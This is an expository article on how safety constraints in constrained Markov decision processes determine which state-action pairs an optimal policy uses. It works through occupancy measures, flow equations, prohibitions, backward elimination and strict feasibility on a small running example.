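# How safety constraints decide which actions an optimal policy uses in a Markov decision process

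## What does it mean for a constraint to bind only some state-action pairs?

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a decision-maker who acts repeatedly. Each action brings an immediate reward and changes, partly at random, the situation the decision-maker faces next. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and it is now the standard model of an agent and its surroundings in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs use rewards to improve their behaviour. The usual aim is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time.

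A safety constraint adds a limit on harm to this aim. Often the harm can occur in only a few situations. A delivery robot, for example, can hit a pedestrian only where there are pedestrians. The constraint then applies to a small part of the model, but it can affect the best policy much more widely, because avoiding a dangerous situation may require acting differently well before reaching it. To trace that effect, we need a way to count how often a policy uses each action in each situation.

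### The model and a running example

A *state* describes the current situation in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve predictions of what comes next. Each state has one or more available *actions*, and a state together with one of its actions is a *state-action pair*, written (s,a). Taking action a in state s earns a *reward* r(s,a) and moves the process to a new state s' with *transition* probability P(s'|s,a). The starting distribution μ gives the probability μ(s) of beginning in state s. The numbers of states and actions are finite unless stated otherwise.

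Rewards that arrive later count for less. A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 at the next step and 0.81 at the step after that. The *return* of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

V = E[ Σ γ^t r(S_t, A_t) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action. In general, the rule may use everything that has happened so far. A policy is *stationary* if its probabilities depend only on the current state, and *deterministic* if it never randomises.

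The running example has γ = 0.9, four states and six state-action pairs. The process starts in A. The last column lists each pair's *cost*, a number that measures harm the way reward measures gain.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | 1 | A | 0 |
| A | dull | 0.5 | A | 0 |
| A | risky | 15 | T | 0 |
| T | onward | 0 | F | 0 |
| F | stop | 0 | Z | 1 |
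| Z | stay | 0 | Z | 0 |

A is the only state with a choice of actions. "Safe" and "dull" keep the process in A, while "risky" gives an immediate reward of 15 and sends the process through T to F, where the harm occurs, and then to the absorbing state Z. The harm therefore occurs two steps after the decision that led to it, in a state that offers no choice.

A policy that always takes the safe action earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy that immediately takes the risky action earns 15 and then nothing, so it is the better policy when there is no constraint.

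### Counting discounted visits

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it visits each pair:

x(s,a) = Σ γ^t P(S_t = s, A_t = a)

A visit that is sure to happen at time 0 adds 1 to the count, one that is sure to happen at time 1 adds γ, and a visit that happens with probability one half adds half as much. The process occupies exactly one pair at every step, so the entries sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 in the example. Some authors multiply the entries by (1−γ) to make them a probability distribution, as Szepesvári (2020) does in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. His formulas carry over after division by (1−γ).

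We can also read the same numbers without discounting. Suppose the process ends with probability 0.1 after each step. Then x(s,a) is the expected number of times the pair occurs before the process ends, and the total of 10 is the expected number of steps.

The occupancy measure is useful because it contains everything needed to compute the return. Take the definition of V, write the expectation at each step as a sum over pairs, and collect the terms that belong to the same pair:

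V = Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} P(S_t = s, A_t = a) r(s,a) = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) r(s,a)

The same steps work for any other number attached to state-action pairs. For a cost c, the expected discounted total is Σ x(s,a) c(s,a). The return and the cost are both linear in x, so doubling the visits to a pair doubles its contribution to each. The return is a much more complicated function of the policy's action probabilities, because changing an action in one state alters how often the process reaches the others.

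### The flow equations

Not every table of nonnegative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. A policy cannot visit F often without visiting T, because T is the only way in. The general condition comes from asking how the process can arrive in a state s. It may start there, which contributes μ(s). Otherwise it arrives at time t+1 from some pair (s',a') that it occupied at time t, and the extra step of delay makes the arrival worth γ times the earlier visit. Adding up over all times gives one equation for each state:

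Σ_a x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} x(s',a') P(s|s',a')

The left side counts discounted visits to s, sorted by the action taken there, and the right side counts arrivals. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the name "flow-conservation constraint", which fits: visits behave like a fluid that enters through μ, runs along the transitions and loses a fraction 1−γ of its volume at every step. For the running example the four equations are:

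- A: x(A,safe) + x(A,dull) + x(A,risky) = 1 + 0.9 x(A,safe) + 0.9 x(A,dull)
- T: x(T,onward) = 0.9 x(A,risky)
- F: x(F,stop) = 0.9 x(T,onward)
- Z: x(Z,stay) = 0.9 x(F,stop) + 0.9 x(Z,stay)

Three deterministic policies start from A, one for each action, and their occupancy measures solve these equations.

| Pair | Always safe | Always dull | Risky at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,safe) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
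| (A,dull) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| (A,risky) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (T,onward) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| (F,stop) | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| (Z,stay) | 0 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Total visits | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Return | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Expected cost | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

"Risky at once" is certain to reach F, but its expected cost is 0.81 because it gets there at time 2 and costs are discounted in the same way as rewards.

### Why the solutions form a polytope

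The flow equations and the requirements x(s,a) ≥ 0 are all linear. A bounded set of points that satisfy finitely many linear equations and inequalities is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, such as a polygon or a cube. If X is the total of all entries x(s,a), summing the flow equations over all states gives X = 1 + γX, because the transition probabilities out of each pair sum to 1. Hence X = 1/(1−γ). No entry is negative, so none can exceed this total, and the set is bounded.

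In the example there are six unknowns and four equations, which leaves a flat two-dimensional figure. The equations for T, F and Z fix the last three entries once x(A,risky) is known, and the equation for A simplifies to

0.1 x(A,safe) + 0.1 x(A,dull) + x(A,risky) = 1

Together with nonnegativity, this describes a triangle whose corners correspond to the three policies in the table. In general, every corner yields a deterministic policy, and every deterministic policy has a corner as its occupancy measure (*Linear programming formulation*, lecture notes, 2026). A linear function on a polytope always attains its maximum at some corner, so an unconstrained decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy.

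To go from a point of the polytope back to a policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_b x(s,b)

At the midpoint of the edge between "always safe" and "risky at once", x(A,safe) = 5 and x(A,risky) = 0.5. The total for A is 5.5, so the policy plays safe with probability 10/11 and risky with probability 1/11 at every step spent in A. The probability of risky is well below 1/2 because a policy that stays in A faces the same choice again at the next step, so even a small chance of risky adds up. Playing each action with probability 1/2 at every step would put about 0.91 on (A,risky), close to the "risky at once" corner.

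It remains to show that the policy obtained by division really has the occupancy measure from which it came. Write ρ(s) for the total of state s and substitute x(s,a) = ρ(s) π(a|s) into the flow equations. They become

ρ(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s'} ρ(s') P_π(s|s')

where P_π(s|s') is the probability of moving from s' to s under π. With γ below 1 this linear system has exactly one solution. The state totals that π actually generates satisfy the same system, so they must equal ρ, and multiplying by π(a|s) recovers every entry of x. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates the result, a theorem in Martin Puterman's textbook on decision processes, as a mapping in both directions between stationary policies and occupancy measures.

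An occupancy measure determines a policy only on the states that the policy visits from the given start. If ρ(s) = 0, we cannot divide by ρ(s), but any choice of action in s gives the same occupancy measure because the process never reaches s.

### Why memory adds nothing in expectation

For expected discounted rewards and costs, a policy with memory can do no more than a stationary one. This holds even if the policy keeps a tally of the harm so far and becomes cautious when the tally is high, or plays safe for exactly ten steps and then takes the risk.

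The flow equations above came from counting arrivals, and that count did not depend on how the policy chose its actions. The occupancy measure of any policy, including one that uses the past, is therefore a nonnegative solution of the flow equations. Dividing the occupancy of each state-action pair by the total for its state gives a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same return and expected costs. Szepesvári gives the full proof.

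Consider a policy that tosses a fair coin once at the start, remembers the result, and either always plays safe or plays risky immediately. Its occupancy measure is the average of two columns of the table, the midpoint from before. The stationary policy that plays risky with probability 1/11 at each step in A has the same occupancy measure, the same return of 12.5 and the same expected cost of 0.405.

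The two policies still differ in their probability of ever reaching F, which might matter to someone worried about safety. The coin-tossing policy reaches F with probability one half. The stationary policy eventually reaches F with probability one, but usually later, when the visit is discounted more heavily. If the discount factor γ represents a real chance that the process ends at each step, this difference disappears, because each policy then has a probability of 0.405 of reaching F before the end. If γ only expresses a preference for early rewards, the two policies carry different risks of ever causing the harm, and a limit on expected discounted cost cannot distinguish them.

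The theorem also depends on discounting. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, notes that a discounted problem with constraints always has a stationary optimal policy. When the objective is instead the average reward per step over an unlimited future, there may be no stationary optimal policy if the process can settle permanently in different groups of states, depending on the policy. In the running example, the coin-tossing policy spends half of its expected long-run time in A and half in Z. No stationary policy can do that, since any fixed chance of playing risky eventually moves all the probability to Z. Kallenberg works through a three-state problem whose optimal policy leaves one state with probability 1/9 at the first step and never afterwards, so the policy depends on the time step.

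Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, prove that an optimal stationary policy exists even for very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. They assume that some policy meets the constraints, that the actions available in each state form a compact set, that rewards and transitions satisfy suitable continuity conditions, and that unbounded rewards do not grow too fast relative to the discounting.

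### Costs, budgets and prohibitions

A *constrained Markov decision process* asks for the policy with the highest return among those that keep one or more expected discounted costs within limits. In terms of occupancy measures the problem reads:

maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)
subject to the flow equations, x ≥ 0, and Σ x(s,a) c_i(s,a) ≤ d_i for each cost c_i

The number d_i is the *budget* for cost c_i. Szepesvári and Feinberg and colleagues write each constraint as a lower bound on an extra reward instead of an upper bound on a cost. The two forms are equivalent after a change of sign.

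A positive budget permits some visits to state-action pairs that have a cost. In the example, a budget of 0.405 on the cost at (F,stop) allows the midpoint policy but excludes "risky at once". A budget of 0.81 or more excludes no policy, since none has an expected cost above 0.81. A constraint is *binding* when it holds with equality at the optimum and removing it would raise the optimal return. The budget of 0.405 is therefore binding, unlike a budget of 1.

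A *prohibition* is a constraint with a nonnegative cost and a budget of zero. Every term in the sum Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) is then nonnegative, so the sum can be zero only if x(s,a) = 0 for every pair with a positive cost. If γ is positive, the policy must therefore visit those pairs with probability zero at every time step, even late ones, which discounting weights less. A single inequality can forbid any number of pairs if each has a cost of 1 and the budget is zero.

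Szepesvári describes a similar encoding for forbidden states but gives the cost for those states a discount factor of zero. Under the definition of return used here, a zero factor would count only a visit at time 0, so the shared positive factor is safer.

The cost must be nonnegative. Otherwise, a policy could offset the cost of visiting a harmful pair by visiting a beneficial pair with negative cost, and a zero budget would forbid only net harm.

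Prohibiting some state-action pairs leaves an ordinary decision process with fewer pairs, provided that some policy can avoid the prohibited ones. The prohibition removes their unknowns from the flow equations, which otherwise keep the same form. A positive budget keeps all the unknowns and adds an inequality that links several of them or caps one at a value above zero. An ordinary decision process has no constraint of that kind.

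Each budget restricts the polytope to one side of a hyperplane. The remaining set, if it is not empty, is still a polytope because finitely many linear inequalities describe it. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this argument for processes with a fixed number of steps. The cut can create new corners, which need not correspond to deterministic policies.

### From linear programming to constrained processes

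Maximising a linear function under linear constraints is linear programming, which was already well established when economists and operations researchers first applied it to decision processes. In Manne's *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* (1959), the unknowns are the joint probabilities x_ij of being in state i and making decision j, a version of the occupancy measure for long-run averages. According to Kallenberg, D'Epenoux introduced the linear program for the discounted case in 1960, and De Ghellinck and Manne each published programs for average reward that year. Kallenberg regards the chapter on state-action frequencies and constraints in Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on finite decision processes as the starting point for the study of constrained problems. After three decades of results, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) became a standard reference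 on the subject. The book characterises the set of achievable occupancy measures, identifies simple classes of policies that contain an optimal one, and uses both to reduce the control problem to a linear program.

In the linear program for a Markov decision process, a limit on total expected cost is one additional row. The limit has no obvious place in dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of its successors, because it applies to the whole process and not to any single state. *Linear programming formulation* presents the ease of adding constraints as a benefit of the linear program over the other methods.

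### What the constraint touches

Strictly speaking, binding is a property of the whole inequality Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d, not of individual state-action pairs. The inequality directly involves only the pairs with nonzero cost, because x(s,a) has a coefficient of zero for the others. In the running example, the constraint is x(F,stop) ≤ d, so the other five pairs do not appear in it.

Many constraints assign a nonzero cost to a wide range of state-action pairs. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, describe a battery-powered transmitter that should use as little power as possible while keeping its average queue of waiting data packets below a threshold. The cost is the length of the queue, so every pair with a nonempty queue has a positive cost. By contrast, a safety constraint that concerns one kind of accident assigns zero cost to nearly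 every pair.

But a zero coefficient does not protect a pair from the constraint's effects, because the flow equations still connect all the entries of x. In the example they give

x(F,stop) = 0.9 x(T,onward) = 0.81 x(A,risky)

for every policy. A limit of d on visits to (F,stop) is therefore exactly the same restriction as a limit of d/0.81 on visits to (A,risky). A designer who removed the cost from F and charged 0.81 for each use of "risky" instead would have written a different constraint on paper and obtained the same set of permitted policies. Which pairs carry the cost is partly a matter of bookkeeping.

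The constraint also affects visits beyond the path to F. The total number of discounted visits is always 10, so any visits the constraint removes from T, F and Z must move to A, the only other state in this example. By the flow equation for A, each unit removed from x(A,risky) adds ten units to x(A,safe) and x(A,dull) combined. Neither of those two actions has any cost, so the rewards alone determine which of them receives the extra visits. An action can therefore go unused in A for a reason unrelated to safety.

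## Does an action go unused because it is unattractive or because it is forbidden?

An optimal policy leaves many state-action pairs unused even when there is no constraint. In the running example without a budget, the best policy takes the risky action at once and never plays safe or dull, although neither is forbidden. We therefore cannot tell from a zero in the occupancy measure alone whether a constraint is responsible. An unused action is unattractive if a high enough reward would bring it into use, and forbidden if no reward would.

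### Why most pairs go unused without a constraint

Some corner of the polytope is always optimal. A process with k states has k flow equations, and a corner of a set described by k equations in nonnegative unknowns has at most k positive entries. With 1,000 states and ten actions in each, there are 10,000 state-action pairs, so at least 9,000 entries of any corner are zero. *Linear programming formulation* uses this count to link corners with deterministic policies. If a corner's policy visits all k states, each state needs at least one positive entry, and since there are at most k, each state has exactly one. A deterministic policy that never visits some states uses fewer than k pairs. For example, "always safe" visits one pair out of six.

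Which pairs go unused depends on the rewards. Let V*(s) be the highest return that any policy can achieve from state s, and let

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V*(s')

be the return from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. V*(s) is the largest of the values Q*(s,a) over the actions in s, so the gap V*(s) − Q*(s,a) is never negative. It measures the loss from using a once in s.

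These losses add up exactly. Take the occupancy measure x of any policy, multiply the flow equation for each state s by V*(s), and add the equations:

Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) V*(s) = Σ_s μ(s) V*(s) + γ Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V*(s')

Adding the policy's return, Σ x(s,a) r(s,a), to both sides turns the last term into Σ x(s,a) Q*(s,a). Rearranging then gives

Σ_s μ(s) V*(s) − Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) r(s,a) = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) (V*(s) − Q*(s,a))

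The left side is the amount by which the policy falls short of the optimum. The right side is a sum of nonnegative terms, so the policy is optimal exactly when every term is zero:

x(s,a) · (V*(s) − Q*(s,a)) = 0 for every pair

Every linear program has a dual. Here the dual minimises the values V(s) subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') for every state-action pair. Each pair corresponds to an unknown in the original program and an inequality in the dual. At an optimum, a pair can have visits only if its inequality holds with equality. This condition is called complementary slackness. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses it to describe how an optimising agent responds to a given reward.

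In the running example, V*(A) = 15 and the other three states have value 0. Playing safe once and then taking the risk gives Q*(A,safe) = 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5, and the same calculation gives Q*(A,dull) = 14. The gaps are 0.5 and 1, so an optimal policy uses neither action. The formula also gives the return of "always safe", which makes ten discounted visits to A and loses 0.5 on each, for a return of 15 − 5 = 10.

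### How a change of reward reverses such a zero

If the optimal policy visits a state, the gap of an unused action there is the rise in reward needed to make that action worth using. Raising the safe action's reward by 0.5, to 1.5, makes it tie with the risky one, and any further rise makes "always safe" the best policy. The dull action needs a rise of 1 to tie, which also takes its reward to 1.5. A rise smaller than the gap doesn't change the optimal policy, because the old values V* still satisfy every inequality in the dual.

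If the optimal policy does not visit the state of a state-action pair, the pair's reward may have to rise further, because it must also make up for any return lost in getting to that state. But a large enough reward will always make the optimal policy use the pair if some policy can reach it. That policy visits the pair x(s,a) > 0 times, so its return grows without limit as the reward rises, while the return of any policy that avoids the pair does not change.

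Some actions are unattractive under every reward in a family. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists every efficient deterministic policy for a process with a fixed number of steps and several rewards. A policy is efficient if no other policy does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. If no policy on the list uses an action, the action will go unused whenever the designer maximises a weighted sum of the rewards with positive weights. The action is still permitted, and a reward outside this family could make it worth using.

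Suppose the risky action's reward is 10 instead of 15, so that it ties with the safe action. Then V*(A) = 10, and both actions have a gap of zero. Every mixture of the two is optimal, so an optimal policy's expected number of visits to (A,risky) can be anything from 0 to 1. Complementary slackness only rules out visits where the gap is positive, so an action with a gap of zero may still go unused.

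How an agent breaks a tie can matter to someone else. Wu and colleagues consider a "leader" who adds rewards to a process to steer a "follower" who maximises return, as when the defender of a computer network plants decoys for an attacker. In one example, the follower crosses a small grid towards a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2, and the leader can place up to one unit of reward on the way to the goal worth 2. If the leader places the whole unit, both routes are worth 3, and the leader receives 1 or 0 depending on which route the follower chooses. If one obstacle is removed, each route has an alternative that collects the same rewards, so no placement can make the best route unique.

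An unused pair with a gap of zero need not involve a tie, however. If the safe action gives a reward of 2, the optimal policy stays in A forever and never visits (T,onward). That pair has a gap of zero because onward is the only action in T, and it goes unused only because entering T is unattractive.

### Working backwards from a prohibited pair

Now restore the original rewards and prohibit (F,stop). Since F has no other action, no policy may enter F, which rules out (T,onward), and so no policy may enter T either. The general procedure, backward elimination, follows this reasoning:

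1. Delete every prohibited pair.
2. Delete every state that has no actions left.
3. Delete every pair that has a positive probability of moving to a deleted state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing more changes.

In the example, the first step deletes (F,stop), which leaves F without an action. Deleting F removes (T,onward) and then T, and deleting T removes (A,risky). The procedure then stops because A still has two actions, neither of which can lead to a deleted state. Z also survives because staying there is harmless. Every round except the last deletes at least one state, so there can be at most one more round than there are states.

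The surviving states are exactly the *viable* states, those from which some policy avoids all prohibited pairs for ever with probability one. A policy that starts in a surviving state and always takes surviving actions never uses a prohibited pair, because those actions are not prohibited and lead only to surviving states. In a deleted state, every action is either prohibited or has a positive probability of moving to a state that the procedure deleted earlier. The same is true in that state, and so on back to a state where every action is prohibited. Any policy that starts in a deleted state, even one with memory, therefore has a positive probability of using a prohibited pair.

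A state can be unviable long before any harm occurs. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot driving along a shelf. The robot fails only if it hits the ground, but once it goes over the edge, it falls at a fixed speed and no control input can prevent the impact. Every position during the fall is therefore unviable, even though the robot is still intact. Viability can also depend on velocity. In another example from the paper, a satellite fails if it comes too close to the planet or drifts out of radio range. Near the outer limit, a satellite at rest can use its thruster to return, but one moving outwards fast enough cannot stop in time.

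Massiani and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, so a system that leaves the viable states is certain to fail. With random transitions, leaving them only makes some chance of harm unavoidable, and backward elimination does not depend on how large that chance is. If T has a second action, "brake", which earns nothing and returns the process to A, then T becomes viable and (A,risky) is kept. The optimal policy alternates between risky and brake, earning 15 every second step for a return of 15/(1 − 0.81), or about 78.9. But if the brake fails once in a thousand uses and lets the process continue to F, the procedure deletes (T,brake), then T, then (A,risky), and the best return falls to 10.

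When every action carries even a small risk of an accident, the procedure deletes every state, so no policy satisfies the prohibition. Massiani and colleagues suggest bounding the risk instead for systems in which no state is safe from disturbances.

The same elimination can also be done by calculating values. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) defines an optimal barrier function that equals 0 for state-action pairs from which some policy is safe, and minus infinity for pairs from which every policy has a nonzero probability of an unsafe event. An average that gives any positive weight to minus infinity is minus infinity, so minus infinity spreads backwards through the process as the deletions do. Adding the barrier to the ordinary value of a policy leaves the value unchanged if the policy is safe and makes it minus infinity otherwise.

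Some limits that permit harm are also prohibitions in this sense. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) treats the requirement that total damage must not exceed k units with probability one. The method adds the remaining allowance to the state, so the forbidden event becomes any damage beyond that allowance. Backward elimination can then remove unsafe state-action pairs from the enlarged process. A pair that is unsafe with a given allowance is also unsafe with a smaller one. A budget on expected cost is different because it limits an average over possible histories and can allow heavy damage in a few of them.

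### The decision process that remains

After the elimination, A keeps the actions safe and dull, and Z keeps its only action. Every surviving pair leads only to surviving states, so its transition probabilities still sum to 1. The result is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer states and actions. The usual equation for the value of A is

V(A) = max(1 + 0.9 V(A), 0.5 + 0.9 V(A))

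which gives V(A) = 10. The optimal policy always plays safe. Playing dull once and then returning to safe gives 9.5, so dull has a gap of 0.5 and goes unused, as it did before the prohibition. Its gap was 1 when the risky action was available, because the best alternative was better. A reward above 1 would bring dull back into use.

No reward can do the same for the action risky. The elimination depends only on which pairs the designer has prohibited and which transitions have positive probability, so changing the rewards does not change its result. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) likewise point out in *Assured RL* that one can identify the policies that satisfy constraints with probability one independently of the rewards. They show that checking whether a pair is safe under a given policy amounts to finding the probability of ever making a prohibited transition. For the same reason,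 they argue that an agent needs a damage signal separate from its reward. Subtracting a penalty from the reward can also keep the optimal policy among the viable states, but how large the penalty must be depends on the rewards.

The remaining problem is an ordinary decision process, so it has a deterministic optimal policy, and one such policy is optimal from every viable starting state. The designer can therefore solve the problem once, without knowing where the process will start. Massiani and colleagues state both properties of the optimal policy for problems that allow no risk, and note that neither holds in general when the limit on risk is positive.

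The same conclusion follows from the shape of the polytope. A *face* of a polytope is the set of points where some linear function is smallest, such as a corner, an edge or a side. The total number of visits to the prohibited pairs is a linear function that is never negative. If some policy avoids those pairs, the permitted occupancy measures are the points where this function is zero, so they form a face. In the running example, this face is the edge of the triangle between "always safe" and "always dull". Every corner of a face is also a corner of the whole polytope, so a prohibition never creates a need to randomise.

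*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that if every policy visits every state, the faces of the polytope match one-to-one with the sets of actions to which a policy can give probability zero. When policies can miss states, several prohibitions may describe the same face, as those on (F,stop), (T,onward) and (A,risky) do here. Different policies can also share a corner. The version with a brake has six deterministic policies, three choices in A times two in T, but only four corners, because the choice in T makes no difference to a policy that never reaches T.

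An action can be both unattractive and forbidden. If the reward for the risky action is only 5, the optimal policy avoids it with or without the prohibition, so the constraint is not binding. The satellite example from Massiani and colleagues is more realistic. The satellite is rewarded only for being in the desired orbit, which it can reach from every viable state, and it gets no reward once it has failed. The optimal policy therefore avoids failure whenever it can, even without a constraint. The prohibition would affect behaviour only if a new reward made failure worthwhile.

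### A test for any set of budgets

Backward elimination applies to prohibitions. For constraints in general, a linear program can find the largest number of visits that a feasible policy makes to a pair:

maximise x(s,a)
subject to the flow equations, x ≥ 0, and Σ x(s',a') c_i(s',a') ≤ d_i for each cost c_i

One program finds the most visits that any policy can make to a state-action pair within the safety budgets, and a second finds the most without the budgets. If the second maximum is zero, no policy can reach the pair, so the constraints are not the reason it goes unused. If only the first maximum is zero, the constraints rule the pair out. If both are positive, some feasible policy visits the pair, so an optimal policy that leaves it unused does so because of the objective.

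| Pair | Most visits, no constraint | Most visits, (F,stop) prohibited | Optimal visits, (F,stop) prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,safe) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (A,dull) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (A,risky) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (T,onward) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| (F,stop) | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| (Z,stay) | 7.29 | 0 | 0 |

Dull and risky have the same entry in the last column but different entries in the third. The pair (Z,stay) is harmless and survives backward elimination, yet the prohibition forces it to zero because the only way from A to Z passes through F. If the process started in Z, it could use the pair freely. To find all the pairs that a prohibition forces to zero, we therefore need to follow the elimination with a forward search from the start, to see which surviving pairs the process can still reach.

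This search is also more reliable than looking for zeros in a numerical solver's output. With γ = 0.9, a visit that is certain to happen at time 200 adds only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the occupancy measure, which a solver could easily round to zero.

A single feasible policy can visit every state-action pair that the constraints do not prevent every policy from visiting. For each such pair, take a feasible occupancy measure that visits it, and average these measures. The average satisfies the flow equations and the budget constraints because both are linear, and it is positive wherever any of the measures is positive. An optimal policy, however, leaves pairs unvisited either because the constraints rule them out or because they yield too little reward.

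Forced zeros also cause trouble for solvers. *Revisiting Degeneracy, Strict Feasibility, Stability, in Linear Programming* (2022) studies programs in which every feasible solution has at least one unknown equal to zero. At every corner of the feasible set, at least one of the unknowns the solver uses to describe that corner is zero, which can make some methods cycle without converging. The paper's remedy, facial reduction, removes the unknowns that must be zero and the equations that become redundant. In the running example with (F,stop) prohibited, the equations for T, F and Z all reduce to 0 = 0, leaving only the equation for A.

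### Room to spare means that no reachable pair is forced to zero

A policy is *strictly feasible* if it satisfies every budget with room to spare. If such a policy exists, the budgets do not force any state-action pair to go unused.

To prove this, write C_i(x) = Σ x(s,a) c_i(s,a) for the expected cost of an occupancy measure. Let y be the occupancy measure of a strictly feasible policy, so that C_i(y) < d_i for every budget. Take any pair that some policy can visit, and let z be the occupancy measure of that policy, however costly it is. For a number ε between 0 and 1, the mixture

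w = (1−ε) y + ε z

is also an occupancy measure, because the polytope contains every point on the line between two of its points. Its costs are

C_i(w) = C_i(y) + ε (C_i(z) − C_i(y))

If z satisfies a budget, so does w. If z breaks budget i, then w still satisfies it as long as

ε ≤ (d_i − C_i(y)) / (C_i(z) − C_i(y))

The right side is positive because y stays strictly below every budget. There are finitely many budgets, so some positive ε works for all of them. The mixture is then feasible, and it visits the chosen pair at least ε times as often as z does, which is more than zero.

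Suppose the budget on the cost at (F,stop) is 0.01. "Always safe" has zero cost, so it is strictly feasible, and "risky at once" has a cost of 0.81. The mixture can therefore give "risky at once" a weight of ε = 0.01/0.81, or about 0.012. The corresponding stationary policy plays risky with probability about 1/800 at each step in A. A budget of one billionth would also leave (A,risky) available, though at a far lower rate. As the budget shrinks to zero, the permitted number of visits to (A,risky) shrinks smoothly, but the set of pairs that a feasible policy can visit changes only at zero.

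The lemma concerns what the constraints permit, and an optimal policy may still leave a permitted pair unused. The lemma also implies that when a constraint does force a pair to zero, some budget leaves no room under any feasible policy. If each budget had a feasible policy that left room under it, the average of those policies would leave room under every budget and would be strictly feasible. So when feasible policies exist but none is strictly feasible, there is at least one budget that every feasible policy uses up exactly.

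A prohibition always has this property, since a nonnegative cost cannot fall below a budget of zero. A single prohibition therefore prevents the lemma from applying to a specification that also contains positive budgets. The designer can do the elimination first and then apply the lemma to the reduced process.

The converse of the lemma fails. Suppose every state-action pair has a cost of 1 and the budget is 10. Every policy in the running example then has an expected cost of exactly 10, so no policy is strictly feasible, yet the constraint excludes no policy.

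### When the budget equals the lowest attainable cost

A positive budget can still force pairs to zero if no policy can achieve a lower cost. Let W*(s) be the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from s, and let

K(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) W*(s')

be the cost of taking a once and minimising cost afterwards. The derivation used for rewards shows that the cost of a policy exceeds the minimum by

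Σ x(s,a) (K(s,a) − W*(s))

No term in this sum is negative. When the budget equals the minimum, the sum must be zero, so the policy must avoid every pair for which K(s,a) is greater than W*(s).

In a variant of the running example, each use of safe costs 0.02 and each use of dull costs 0.01, perhaps through wear on a machine, while (F,stop) still costs 1. "Always dull" now costs 0.1, "always safe" costs 0.2, and "risky at once" still costs 0.81. With a budget of 0.1, only "always dull" is feasible, so the constraint rules out safe and risky and leaves only dull, previously the least attractive action. The best return falls to 5. With a budget of 0.11, "always dull" costs less than the budget, so by the lemma a feasible policy can again visit every pair.

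A budget equal to the lowest attainable expected cost thus behaves like a prohibition, even if that cost is greater than zero. Deleting the pairs that raise the expected cost above this minimum leaves an ordinary decision process, in which the rewards determine which of the remaining actions are optimal. The feasible set is again a face of the polytope, the set of points where the cost is smallest. In a true prohibition, this smallest cost is zero. If a designer sets the budget at an estimate of the minimum and the estimate is slightly too low, no policy is feasible. If it is slightly too high, no reachable pair is forced to zero.

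A requirement to take some actions can rule out others, just as a limit on harm can. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) lets the designer set lower and upper bounds on the discounted visits to individual state-action pairs. An upper bound of zero forbids a pair. A lower bound on one pair can also force other pairs to zero, because the total number of discounted visits is fixed. In the running example, requiring ten visits to (A,safe) leaves none for any other pair, while requiring 9.9 leaves 0.1 for the other pairs and forces none of them to zero.

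### Zero frequency under a long-run average

All of this assumes that an entry of zero means the policy never visits the pair. That is true of discounted visits but not of long-run averages. Under an average criterion the occupancy measure records the long-run fraction of time spent on each pair, which Müller and Montúfar define as the limit, as T grows, of

(1/T) Σ P(S_t = s, A_t = a), summed over t = 0, …, T−1

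Any finite number of visits contributes nothing to this limit. "Risky at once" is certain to reach F but does so only once, so the fraction of time it spends there and its average cost are both zero.

A constraint that limits average cost to zero may therefore permit the accident it was meant to prevent, even as part of an optimal policy. Suppose staying in Z gives a reward of 2 per step. The average reward is then 2 for "risky at once" and 1 for "always safe". The risky policy maximises average reward and satisfies the constraint, although it is certain to cause the harm. Where an agent can repeat a harmful action, it can even do so infinitely many times and keep the average cost at zero if the uses become rare enough, for example at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

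Turning average frequencies back into a policy raises a related problem. Where the total for a state is zero, Singh and colleagues let the policy follow a rule fixed in advance. The choice of rule doesn't matter with discounting, but with averages the process may pass through the state before it settles into its long-run behavior, and a badly chosen rule could select a prohibited action there.

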